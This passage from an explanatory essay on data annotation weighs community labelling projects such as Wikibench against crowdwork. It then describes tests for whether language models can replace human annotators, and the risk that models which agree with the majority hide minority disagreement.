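The difference in cost may be smaller than it seems. Each of the 12 Wikibench editors gave more than 50 labels, and half gave more than 150. Even if all 12 had accepted payment, the study would have paid $1,800 for at least 1,200 labels, or at most $1.50 each. That price covers the editors' time for discussions and interviews, but not the researchers' time. The median wage in the union's survey was $15 an hour, so a five-minute rating task would cost $1.25 in wages alone.

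Reaching a consensus on every item takes a lot of time. Kuo and colleagues estimated that each of the five editors who rechecked the 33 edits would need about three hours, or about 27 minutes of combined work per edit. English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day. Participation this intensive makes sense for definitions, test sets and recurring mistakes, but not for labelling every item.

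A participatory project can also end up representing only a few people. In Wikibench, 43% of edits had a label from just one person, so their "consensus" was the first editor's opinion. Most of these edits came in after participants had begun to leave the study. One editor also worried that people would follow the "big guys" because everyone could see who had given each label, a risk that doesn't arise when crowdworkers label separately.

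The choice of participants matters even more. All 12 Wikibench editors had experience of patrolling, so people who remove edits judged which ones were damaging. Newcomers who see their work removed might have defined damage differently. Halfaker and Geiger cite research that blames impersonal quality control for a long decline in the number of Wikipedia editors. OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people reached a broader public but gave participants less power over the rules than Wikibench's editors had over their definitions.

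None of these studies had crowdworkers and community members label the same items and then trained the same model on each set of labels, so they can't show which approach produces a better model for the same money. Kuo and colleagues leave systematic comparisons between Wikibench and other ways of handling disagreement to future research. Anyone who runs such a test must decide whose judgements count as correct, because a model trained on a community's labels will have an advantage if the test labels come from the same community.

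### When models label the routine items

Both approaches change when models do most of the labelling and people see only the remaining items. Before a project hands routine items to a model, it needs to know whether the model can replace its annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to check this with at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

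1. Leave out one annotator and compare their labels with those of the remaining annotators. Do the same with the model's labels.
2. Calculate how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
3. Test whether the model does significantly better, after subtracting an allowance from the person's result because people cost more. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
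4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On comment B, which three annotators called not toxic and two called toxic, a model that answers "not toxic" wins against both dissenters and ties with the other three, while a model that answers "toxic" ties with all five. On comment C, a model that recognises the slur loses to all five annotators, who missed it, because the test measures closeness to the people a project hired and gives no credit for knowing something they didn't.

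Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha. A model passes if the rise in disagreement is clearly below 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.4, disagreement is 0.6, so the allowed drop in alpha is 0.06.

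Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the hate speech dataset. One image dataset had independently established correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Nine model and prompt combinations were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

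#### Agreement that people don't share

A model can pass these tests while hiding disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score on their measure for comparing models. Two such models would agree on every comment that has a majority, including those that split people 3–2. Of the 71 models that passed Omar and colleagues' test with the standard prompt, 49 raised agreement above the level among people. These models may have been more careful than a typical annotator, or they may have left out a minority's view.

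Omar and colleagues simulated this with two groups of annotators who had different standards. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger one dominated. They suggest testing a model within each group separately. If nobody has recorded the groups, a stricter version of the test also fails models that raise agreement too much.

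The risk grows if a project uses agreement between models to decide which items people see. If a site had shown people only the tweets on which Leonardelli and colleagues' five classifiers disagreed, people would have missed more than a quarter of the tweets that split human annotators 3–2. Those classifiers are old and had similar training, so the share may differ for current models. A project can estimate its own risk by comparing how often its models agree with one another and with people, as Rizvi did for the dataset on prejudice against autistic people.

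The quality checks for the remaining human work also need to change. Two careful annotators might agree on 98% of easy comments and 60% of hard ones. If 90% of comments are easy, they agree on about 94% overall. Once models label the easy comments, the annotators agree on only 60% of the rest, although neither has become less careful. A platform that suspends workers whose agreement falls below 80% would suspend both. Short time limits also make less sense, because every remaining item needs thought.

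Sending people a random sample of the items on which models agree would show how often the models miss a human disagreement. But the sample would reveal the problem with comment C only if one of those people knew the slur. The site could therefore also let readers from the targeted groups choose items to check, as Wikibench's editors did while patrolling.
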